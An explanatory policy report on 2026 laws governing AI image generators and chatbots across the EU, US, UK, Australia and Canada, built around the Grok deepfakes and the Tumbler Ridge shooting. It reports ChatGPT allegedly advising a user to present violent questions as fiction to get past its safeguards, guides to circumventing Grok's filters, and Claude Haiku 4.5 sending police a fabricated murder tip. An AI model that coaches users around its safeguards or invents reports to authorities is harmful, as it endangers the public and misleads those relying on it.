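Reuters journalists tested Grok in January, after X announced its technical restrictions. They uploaded photos of themselves and their colleagues and told Grok that the people shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and for 29 of 43 in a second round later that month. The drop from 82% to 67% may reflect better safeguards, but with so few prompts it could also be chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or very similar requests.

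The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) mentioned the Reuters findings again in October, when Ofcom disclosed new restrictions on Grok. By then Wired had found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Wired's finding doesn't establish when users made the images, but Clubic also reports that guides to getting round the restrictions circulated openly. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market filing.

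### What the EU ban covers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) mainly simplifies and delays parts of the AI Act, but it also added two bans to Article 5, the Act's list of forbidden practices. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

Article 5(1)(ba) bans AI systems that generate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The consent must cover that particular use, so a woman who agreed to pose nude for a photographer has not consented to a chatbot generating nude images of her.

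Article 5(1)(bb) covers CSAM as defined in an earlier EU directive. It applies regardless of consent, and the material doesn't have to show a real child. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, a network of reporting hotlines, notes that AI can now make realistic abuse images without starting from a photograph of any child.

The ban doesn't cover most of what Grok did in January. The regulation's preamble excludes realistic pictures of partly naked people if their intimate parts aren't visible and they aren't engaged in sexually explicit activity. The prompt "Put her in a bikini" normally produces such a picture. Exposed buttocks count as intimate, so the ban could cover a picture of a woman in a thong but not a nearly identical one of her in a larger bikini. Some of the 23,000 images of children may also not meet the definition of CSAM.

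The legislators set this limit because a ban on all images of people in revealing clothes would catch online shops that let customers try on swimwear virtually, and a regulator would have to decide which dresses are sexual. But the woman in the edited holiday photo has suffered an indignity in front of everyone she knows, and she will have to rely on data protection, criminal or other law.

### When a provider breaks the ban

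Under Article 5(1a), a provider is responsible if the system's intended purpose is to produce the forbidden material. A provider is also responsible if three conditions are all met. The material must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, capabilities or features, getting it must not require significant technical modification, and the system must lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct observed or reported misuse.

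Because the output must be "reproducible", a provider isn't liable for a single one-off image. Because the wording also covers foreseeable misuse, a provider can't simply cite its terms of service and blame the user, as X did in January. The preamble lists measures that might be adequate, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abusive accounts. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

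The ban applies most clearly to nudify apps, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. These apps are made to produce the forbidden material, so a provider can't escape the ban by adding a filter that misses most requests. Under the AI Act, marketing counts as evidence of intended purpose, so an app advertised as a "clothes remover" can't avoid the ban with a notice that it is for entertainment. If the provider called it a fashion editor instead, the app would still have to pass the test for foreseeable outcomes. The law does allow an app that makes intimate pictures of consenting adults, provided it has a reliable way to collect and prove their consent. Asking the user to tick a box would hardly be enough, because the consent has to come from the person in the picture.

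A general image model with filters is harder to judge. Suppose it receives 10,000 requests a day for nudes of real people and blocks 99.5% of them, so that 50 pictures still get through. The provider could argue that the filter is very good, but a user who keeps trying can beat it. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, a user who makes 200 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one picture. Suspending the account after five attempts cuts that chance to about 2.5%. The real chance would probably be higher, because users learn from refusals, but limiting repeated attempts would still help a great deal.

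A regulator could also try the same prompts on several products, as Reuters did. If ChatGPT and Gemini refuse a request that another chatbot grants four times out of five, that chatbot's provider will struggle to argue that adequate safeguards don't exist. The comparison would help a case under the new ban only if the pictures showed intimate parts, so a test using bikini pictures wouldn't help.

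For an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, the developer's responsibility depends on how much work the alteration takes. If a user retrains the model on thousands of nude photos, that is probably a significant technical modification, and the original developer isn't responsible for the result. If the only safeguard is a filter that a user can switch off by deleting one line of code, the developer probably is responsible. An intermediate case is a small add-on file that someone else has trained and the user only installs. The file is easy to install but was hard to make, and the article doesn't specify whose effort counts.

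Anyone who publishes a version of an open model altered to make nudes becomes the provider of a system with a forbidden purpose. The original developer can't recall copies already downloaded, so the preamble requires only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer released the system. Developers of open models therefore have good reason to remove nude images from the training data before release, since protections added later are easier to remove.

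The article may also not cover model weights published on their own. It bans AI systems, and the AI Act distinguishes a model from a complete system that people can use. A developer who publishes only weights could try to argue that the ban doesn't apply, but that argument would probably fail if the developer also provided a simple web page for entering prompts.

### Users and exceptions

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. A designer who uses a badly protected image generator for furniture catalogues does not break it, even if the generator accidentally produces a nude. But the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a pupil who makes a fake nude of a classmate on his phone seems to be outside the ban, and the school and the police have to rely on other law. A separate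 EU directive requires member states, by June 2027, to criminalise sharing such images with the public where this is likely to cause serious harm.

The exceptions mostly protect harmless work. The ban doesn't apply to cartoons, to art that doesn't show identifiable people realistically, or to edits that leave the nudity unchanged, such as replacing the background. Doctors can use AI on medical images such as mammograms, and in an emergency they can do so even if the patient can't consent.

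For CSAM, the exception depends on whether national law gives a person a right to handle the material. The preamble mentions police work and tests of whether a system complies with the ban. Without that right, a safety tester who gets a chatbot to produce CSAM may have committed a crime. The same test could therefore be lawful in one member state and criminal in another, which might discourage researchers from testing the systems that most need it.

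### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the higher figure is the limit for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized businesses. The lower limit makes sense for an honest start-up but is oddly lenient for a small nudify site. A site with an annual turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000. An order to withdraw from the market would be a much greater threat to such a site.

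National authorities enforce the ban alongside the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The AI Office alone supervises a system if the same corporate group made both the system and its underlying model, or if the system is built into a very large platform. Grok meets both conditions on X. For an embedded system, the AI Office is supposed to start with the platform's risk assessments and audits under the DSA, but X left Grok out of its assessments. The AI Office can still investigate Grok itself. National authorities normally handle nudify sites built on someone else's open-weight model.

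People can complain to the authorities or go straight to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The Commission also published draft guidelines on how the ban works and invited comments until 8 January 2027. Companies have therefore had to comply for at least five weeks without final guidance, although they have had the text of the law since July.

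On the first day, the Commission also used the DSA to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep people from finding nudify apps. This is a good approach, because a site owner can easily change web address but can't easily replace Google. The Commission didn't name X, though X was already under investigation. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch describes the problem on X as much bigger than Grok and says X blocked the group's research into it.

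### Is the ban vague, unnecessary or toothless?

The complaint about vagueness is partly justified, because Article 5(1a) specifies which error providers must prevent but not how often they may make it. The article requires safeguards that "reliably" prevent the material, while the preamble allows safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, which could be a quite different standard. A preamble can help a court interpret an article but can't override it. A fixed limit like China's would be clearer, though providers could train their models just to pass the test.

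Over-refusal may be the bigger practical problem. The ban has no equivalent of China's limit on refusals, and a provider that risks losing 7% of its turnover will probably refuse some lawful requests. For example, the ban allows providers to generate a realistic diagram to help a woman check her breasts for lumps, but does not require them to do so.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new law or should have enforced the ones it had. Her point is strong in Grok's case, because X already had a duty under the DSA to assess and reduce the risk of illegal images, and the Commission had still not reached a decision nearly eleven months after opening its case. A second law that the Commission also enforces won't by itself make it act faster. Vergnolle also fears that if the DSA fails in a case about CSAM, where the illegality is least in doubt, regulators will have little hope of using it against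 disinformation or addictive design.

The objection is weaker for nudify sites. Most are far too small for the DSA's duties on systemic risk, and rules about removing posts don't cover a site that sends the picture only to the person who ordered it. Data protection law can apply to them, and in October 2025 the Garante used it to ban one app, Clothoff, in Italy. But the new ban lets an authority act against the tool itself without first working out how it processes personal data.

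Nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still online on the afternoon the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), which cites a study by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation for the Green group in the European Parliament. The tenth, which was governed by Estonian law, seemed to have disappeared. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green MEP who has been a target of deepfakes, compared the ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

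No authority could have finished a case by the first day, so a check that day is a harsh test. But the date had been public since July, and authorities could have warned the sites in advance. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, had set up its AI Office only five months earlier. Judging by the Estonian site, the ban seems to work best on companies with a real presence in Europe. For the others, authorities will have to persuade search engines, app stores, payment firms and internet providers to cut them off. Even if the sites were completely blocked in the EU, about five-sixths of their visits would be unaffected.

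### The American removal duty

The United States regulates the publication of these images more than the tools that make them. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime under certain conditions to knowingly publish non-consensual intimate images, including realistic AI-generated ones. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor.

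Since 19 May 2026, the act has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown or someone acting for them. They must also make reasonable efforts to find and delete known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements. When the January images appeared, only the act's criminal provisions were in force.

The removal duty helps a victim only after she finds the picture and sends a signed request. Like the DSA's notice system, it can't keep up with a chatbot that constantly makes new pictures. At the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimated rate of about 190 a minute, Grok would have made some 547,000 more sexualised images in the 48 hours that X had to remove one. The victim might need to send another request for a slightly different picture, because it isn't an identical copy.

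Many of those images would fall outside the act anyway because, like the EU ban, it covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct, not ordinary bikinis. The act applies mainly to services where users share content, so a standalone chatbot that gives a picture only to the person who asked for it may have no duty to remove it. In that case, the victim can invoke the act only after someone posts the picture or threatens to.

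Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, worry instead that platforms will delete too much. The act protects a company from liability if it removes a lawful picture in good faith but exposes it to a penalty if it leaves an unlawful one up, and the 48-hour deadline leaves little time to investigate. Someone could use a false request to suppress a news photograph or a consenting performer's work. The act gives the person who posted the picture no formal way to object. A right of appeal after removal would reduce this danger without delaying removal for real victims.

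## British and Australian rules for standalone chatbots, 2026

The Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on harmful online content, also works poorly when a chatbot gives its output to only one person. Parliament passed it in October 2023 to regulate social networks, search engines and pornography sites. Ofcom could use it against X over Grok's sexualised images, but not over similar images that people made in Grok's own app.

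### Which chatbots the Act covers

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) lists three kinds of chatbot that the Online Safety Act covers: those that let users share content with one another, those that search more than one website or database, and those that can generate pornography. The Act does not cover other chatbots, regardless of what they tell users.

The Act can cover a chatbot without covering all of its answers. Ofcom (2026) explained on 3 February that the Part 3 duties on illegal content and protecting children apply only to content that users share with each other or find through a search. Part 5 requires services that publish pornography to have highly effective age checks.

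Grok shows the line most clearly because xAI offers it both on X and as a standalone app. On X, Grok posted its pictures where other users could see them, so Part 3 applied. In the app, the same model could make the same picture for one person without searching for anything, and Ofcom concluded that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there, including sexual images of children. It could only consider whether xAI had adequate age checks for pornography. Since 6 February it has been an offence to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent, so a user could face prosecution for a picture that the provider had no duty under the Act to prevent.

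Part 3 of the UK's Online Safety Act covers what ChatGPT finds in a web search. If a teenager tells ChatGPT about wanting to die and it replies without searching, Part 3 doesn't cover the reply. The same conversation with a user-made character on Character.AI might be covered, because Ofcom has said since 2024 that a chatbot one user creates and others can talk to counts as user-generated content. It's hard to see why a suicidal teenager should have more protection when talking to a user-made character than when talking to ChatGPT.

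Ofcom's rules covered Joi.com, a generative AI service, because it met the pornography test. On 15 January, Ofcom began investigating whether its owner, Novi, had assessed if children were likely to use the service and had proper age checks to keep them from pornography, according to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026). Ofcom would have had no case if Joi.com had offered equally intense relationships without pornography, search or sharing.

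### The British plan to close the gap

On 16 February 2026 the UK government announced that it would bring chatbot providers under the Online Safety Act's illegal content duties, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026). It added a clause to the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament, to let ministers write the new duties later through regulations. The clause would let ministers amend any provision of the Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content, and a critic quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* objected to the breadth of this power. Parliament can reject regulations but normally can't amend them.

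On 18 March the House of Lords voted for a tougher approach, making it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, while the government preferred regulation, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government had the better argument for general-purpose chatbots, because a regulator can ask whether a provider took sensible precautions without requiring it to promise that its model will never give an illegal answer, which no provider can do.

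The Crime and Policing Bill became law on 29 April. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) describes the Act's new offences as targeting tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* also lists an offence of supplying a chatbot that generates prohibited content, but the government's plan for closing the gap relies on the power to make regulations.

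Ministers took the first step towards using that power on 8 December, when the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) opened a seven-week consultation. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the government is asking how, rather than whether, to close the gap, and proposes a new category of AI services for Ofcom to oversee. Under the plan in DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), providers would have to assess and reduce the risk of their service generating illegal material. They would face the same maximum fine as X, which for a large company is 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue.

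None of this applies yet. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and ministers intend to put regulations before Parliament later that year. They still have to decide which services to include and exactly what those services must do. The consultation covers image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026) reports that it also covers coding tools and possible targeted exemptions.

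The Act's definition of illegal content may be a bigger problem than its list of services. Content is illegal under the Act if it amounts to an offence, and encouraging suicide is an offence only if someone intends to encourage it. For automated tools, the relevant intent is that of whoever can be assumed to control them. But OpenAI doesn't intend ChatGPT to encourage suicide, and a suicidal user probably isn't committing an offence against himself. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* points out that a company has no duty to act on content outside the definition. Unless the regulations change this test, they could bring every chatbot under the Act and still not cover conversations like Adam Raine's.

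### Separate rules for under-18s

The government is using a second law from April 2026, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, for its measures on children. *Growing up in the online world* (2026), a June progress statement from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), proposed keeping under-18s off chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content and barring other chatbots from offering children features that enable sexual role play. In July the government added mandatory breaks for users under 18, according to MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026).

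The first regulations under this plan will ban under-16s from social media, probably from spring 2027. DSIT promised further regulations by July 2027, presumably including rules for chatbots. On 9 December, a cross-party group of MPs and peers called for stronger regulation of the AI services children use and more consistent teaching about AI, according to Politics Home's *Cross-Party MPs And Peers Demand Stronger Regulation Of AI Used By Children* (2026).

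Ofcom published figures on 24 November that indicate how many children the rules would affect. It surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17, and their parents, in August and September. Of the children who use the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). The figure for adults was 64%, according to Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*. Of the children who used chatbots, 35% did so every day.

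Of the children who used chatbots, 53% gave schoolwork as a reason, and 9% said they wanted company or someone to talk to. That 9% is about 7% of all children online. Britain has roughly 8 million children of that age, so more than half a million may be using chatbots for company. The number who rely on chatbots for emotional support could be higher, because a child who asks for advice about a quarrel with a friend may not think of it as company. The survey didn't measure harm, and some of these children may benefit from having a chatbot to talk to.

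A ban on sexual role play won't make much difference to most under-18s. In *The UK plans to ban romantic AI chatbots for under-18s*, Reinecke, Lyreskog and colleagues welcome the government's attention to the risks young people face online but argue that young people have bigger worries about AI.

### Australia's codes

DSIT described Britain as the first country to ban sexualised chatbots for under-18s, but Australia had required companion chatbots to block sexually explicit material or check users' ages since 9 March 2026.

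Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, industry associations draft codes for their own sectors. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, decides whether to register each code, and companies must obey the ones she registers. If a draft is too weak, she can impose her own standard.

The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, needed that threat to get stronger codes from industry. Her office, eSafety, asked for codes on age-inappropriate content in July 2024. In April 2025 she told the industry associations that their drafts did too little about chatbots simulating sexualised interactions with children, and left it largely to parents to turn on protections that eSafety thought should be on by default. On 9 September 2025 she registered six codes, which included rules for generative AI and companion chatbots. According to eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots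 that encourage suicide*, companion chatbots were included because many could have sexually explicit conversations with minors, and because of allegations that they encouraged suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating.

A companion chatbot that can produce sexually explicit or other age-restricted material must either prevent such output or check that users are adults. It must also provide information about crisis and mental health services. Bird & Bird's *Digital Duty of Care* lists the accepted age checks, including automated recognition, identity documents, digital ID and credit cards. There are nine codes, and companies had until 27 June to introduce some of the age checks, according to eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026).

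The codes let companies choose between blocking the material for everyone and checking users' ages, which is a good feature. A company that doesn't want to collect identity documents can block the material, and an adult who doesn't want to show a passport can use that company's chatbot. But the codes focus on types of content, so they may not cover a chatbot that begs a lonely child not to log off without saying anything explicit or violent.

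If a company breaks a code, the Commissioner can direct it to comply. The company risks the largest civil penalty, up to A$49.5 million, only if it ignores that direction, according to Medianet (2026).

Before the codes took effect, she used another power to demand information, sending legal notices in October 2025 to the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. Their answers, published in March 2026, showed that most of the services relied on users to state their own age, according to CADE's *Australia regulator warns AI companions pose risks to children online*. Nomi and Chub AI told eSafety that they had no dedicated trust and safety staff or moderators.

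The notices still had some effect. Character Technologies reported that it had introduced or was planning age checks, limits on open-ended chats and software to detect users' moods, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Character Technologies*. Chai's changes included redirecting prompts linked to certain harms as users typed them. The companies were also facing lawsuits or new laws elsewhere, so the changes can't be attributed to the notices alone.

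### An old law or a new code

Whether Britain's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot depends on how content reaches the user. That is a poor guide to how dangerous a chatbot is, though it made sense for social networks, which mostly carry what other people write. Adding web search to a companion app makes it no riskier for a lonely teenager, yet brings part of the app under the Act. Australia's codes apply according to what a product can generate, so a company can't avoid them by leaving out search and sharing.

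The proposed British rules would be stronger in other ways. They would protect adults as well as children from illegal content, and the fines could be far larger. A company with £5 billion in qualifying revenue could be fined up to £500 million. Australia deals with CSAM and pro-terror material in a separate set of codes and standards. Its age-restricted codes mainly concern content that is legal for adults, which the regulator called "lawful but awful", according to AEI's *Australian Regulator Takes Aim at Chatbots* (2025). The British extension wouldn't cover such content.

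Australia's rules took 20 months from the request for drafts to the start date. Britain's will have taken about 22 months from the February announcement if they take effect at the end of 2027. Britain will also inherit the problems of a law that is still being put into practice. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), the committee's chair cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties to protect them began.

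### Privacy, private conversations and small companies

Australian users may have to prove their age to companies they have little reason to trust. According to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*, services, not the government, run the age checks, which must comply with privacy law. This should reassure people who fear a government register of sexual chatbot users. It is less reassuring about leaks, because a company with no safety staff could end up holding a copy of someone's passport.

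The British government expects that many adults won't need a new age check under its social media ban. DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026) gives the example of an account that has been open for more than 16 years. ChatGPT is only four years old, so adults can't prove their age that way, and more of them may need a credit card or a face scan.

People also tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell anyone else, and a duty to prevent illegal output gives companies a reason to monitor those conversations. DCMS treats this privacy as part of the danger, because chatbots often talk to one person for hours where neither parents nor regulators can see. The Online Safety Act already requires companies to consider users' privacy when choosing safety measures, and it bars Ofcom's codes from recommending automated scanning of private messages between users. Ministers will have to decide whether conversations with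 a chatbot deserve similar protection.

A chatbot has to process every word to reply, so automatically filtering its answers intrudes much less than scanning messages between friends. The intrusion becomes serious when the company's staff read the conversation or report it to the police. The regulations could require the filter without requiring staff to read or report conversations.

Compliance costs are hardest on small companies. When the government announced its plan in February, Lauro Fava of the law firm Pinsent Masons warned that chatbots would probably need tailored rules, which would complicate an Act he already considers too prescriptive. Ian Murray, the online safety minister, has promised "proportionate" regulation, and exemptions could spare a two-person firm that sells a spelling tutor. But an exemption based on size alone would be a mistake, because Nomi and Chub AI, which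 are much smaller than OpenAI, had nobody dedicated to users' safety.

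## Duties to report incidents, 2026

A duty to report incidents may require a company to inform a regulator, the police or the public, and the right recipient depends on what the information is for. A regulator can look for the same fault in other products without knowing the user's name, but the police can do little without it. Published figures let outsiders compare companies and should contain no personal names. Legislators have mostly written these duties separately, so a company may have one of them without the others.

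### Telling a regulator that a system failed

The EU's AI Act lists the widest range of harms. An incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report such an incident to the national market surveillance authority once it finds that the system caused the harm or is reasonably likely to have caused it. Before telling the authority, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

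The duty to report incidents under Article 73 of the EU AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the original date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but no system falls under it yet. The amendments described in Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) took effect six days before that date. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they postpone sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in the ninth chapter, so its date did not change, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. In practice, the duty starts on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). Systems built into regulated products have until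 August 2028.

The European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidance in September 2025. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists warning authorities early and fixing problems quickly among the aims. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes that the draft also covers overlaps with other EU reporting duties, which should save some companies from filing the same report twice. The guidance won't help much with ordinary chatbots, which aren't normally classed as high-risk.

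Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the models underlying chatbots. It requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines in days and counts harm to mental as well as physical health. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and made clear that filing one isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which matters to a company being sued over the same event.

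In the United States, the states have acted first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, the ones trained with the most computing power. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
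- a model's deception of its own developer, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute in a specified way, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

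New York's RAISE Act uses much the same definition but a shorter deadline.

| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline | Recipient | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | National market surveillance authority | In practice, December 2027 |
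| Code of Practice, under Article 55 | Serious incidents involving the most advanced models, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | AI Office | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |

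In California, the deadline shortens to 24 hours if the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027 and also requires yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028.

The definition of a reportable incident affects how much a regulator hears far more than the deadline does. New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours applies only to incidents that meet its definition. If someone stole a model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, California wouldn't require a report of the theft alone, while a company following the European code would have five days to report it.

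Legislators wrote all of the American laws with rare disasters in mind, not the failures that made chatbots notorious. A high threshold keeps an emergency office from being overwhelmed by complaints about rude answers, but it also means the office learns very little from year to year. In aviation, by contrast, American pilots have reported near misses to a confidential NASA system since 1976, because the same mistake may kill people the next time.

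Such a system would have suited a small incident in July 2026. The Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it sent Philadelphia's police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them. The criticism was reasonable, but nobody died and the incident did not make a catastrophe more likely, so none of the rules in the table would have set Anthropic a deadline for reporting it.

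### A common form and the public databases

A company that operates in many countries could have to describe one incident in several ways. To prevent this, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a common reporting framework in February 2025. It has 29 items, seven of them mandatory, including what happened, who was harmed and how severely. No company has to fill it in unless a national law adopts it. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* aims to align European reports with the framework and with the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which collects incidents from the news.

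The AI Incident Database relies heavily on press coverage. It files TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) with other stories about the same case, so researchers can follow how the accounts change. Anyone can read the database, whereas California exempts the reports it receives under SB 53 from its public records law. But journalists usually learn of a bad answer in a private chat only if a family finds it and decides to talk to them.

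### Tumbler Ridge

The shooting in TechCrunch's story is the main reason governments now discuss whether chatbot companies should have to call the police. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, shot her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and one other person at a school before killing herself. About 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

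OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. They banned the account but made no referral. In a letter to Canadian ministers, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning". TechCrunch reports that staff debated calling the police, and The Next Web (2026) reports that employees recommended it and OpenAI overruled them.

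The requirement that a threat be "imminent" may explain why the reviewers did not report the user to the police. The shooting came eight months after the ban, too long for it to count as imminent in the ordinary sense. The reviewers could therefore have applied the rule correctly and still made a decision that is now widely regretted. An imminence test suits a hostage-taking, where the police have minutes to act, but it works badly for a teenager whose plans are still forming, when there is the most time to intervene.

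The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT either. OpenAI found a second account after her name became public, although it had a system for catching people who return after a ban.

The company's output controls may have failed too. The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026) summarises a September Mother Jones article reporting that ChatGPT described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised her to present her questions as fiction to get around its safeguards. If that is accurate, there were several chances to intervene before a call to the police.

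### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now asks mental health and behavioural experts to help with hard cases. The company no longer requires a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack before it considers a referral. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users and regular reviews of the thresholds that trigger a flag.

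She dated the work on the criteria to "several months ago", which suggests that OpenAI had relaxed its test before the shooting but hadn't gone back to the accounts it had already reviewed. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, asked OpenAI to reassess everything it had flagged in the past year to see whether any of it should be referred to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

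In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". Most of what outsiders know about the case still comes from leaks and OpenAI's letters. The province's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents about it, which the company is contesting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). If OpenAI had been required to report to a regulator, the province would have had at least a basic account without a court fight.

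### Existing duties to tell the authorities

No Canadian law required OpenAI to call the police, but federal privacy law allowed companies to disclose personal information without consent in a life-threatening emergency. American law permits similar disclosures.

In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or ought to know, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Many American states have since adopted some version of the rule. It depends on a professional relationship with one patient, which a company with hundreds of millions of users doesn't have, and no court has extended it to a chatbot. The case also shows that alerting the police may not prevent harm. The therapist had called the campus police, who briefly detained the patient, found him rational and let him go. He killed Tatiana Tarasoff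 about two months later.

Online services in the United States must report apparent child sexual abuse material as soon as reasonably possible once they actually know it is on their service. Reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit clearing house that passes them to the police. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence. The law doesn't require providers to search for the material.

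Reporting abuse images works tolerably well because the material is itself illegal, so reviewers don't have to predict what anyone will do. Violent conversations are harder to assess because talking about violence is usually legal, and reviewers have to guess what a stranger will do next.

The EU comes closest to a general duty to report. Under Article 18 of the DSA, a hosting service that becomes aware of information raising a suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, including one that is only likely to happen, must promptly inform the police or courts of the member state concerned. Suspicion is a much lower standard than OpenAI's old test of credible and imminent planning, and Van Rootselaar's chats might well have met it, since staff were worried enough to argue about them.

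Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers only hosts. ChatGPT stores what its users type, so it is arguably a host for their side of the conversation, though no EU court has ruled on this. Host status could help OpenAI defend itself against lawsuits over stored content, but it could also require the company to report users' threats.

### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (2026), a digital safety bill, in the House of Commons on 10 June. It covers chatbots that can simulate a lasting human relationship, which probably includes ChatGPT. If a user expresses an intention to commit suicide, harm themselves or do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available at that moment.

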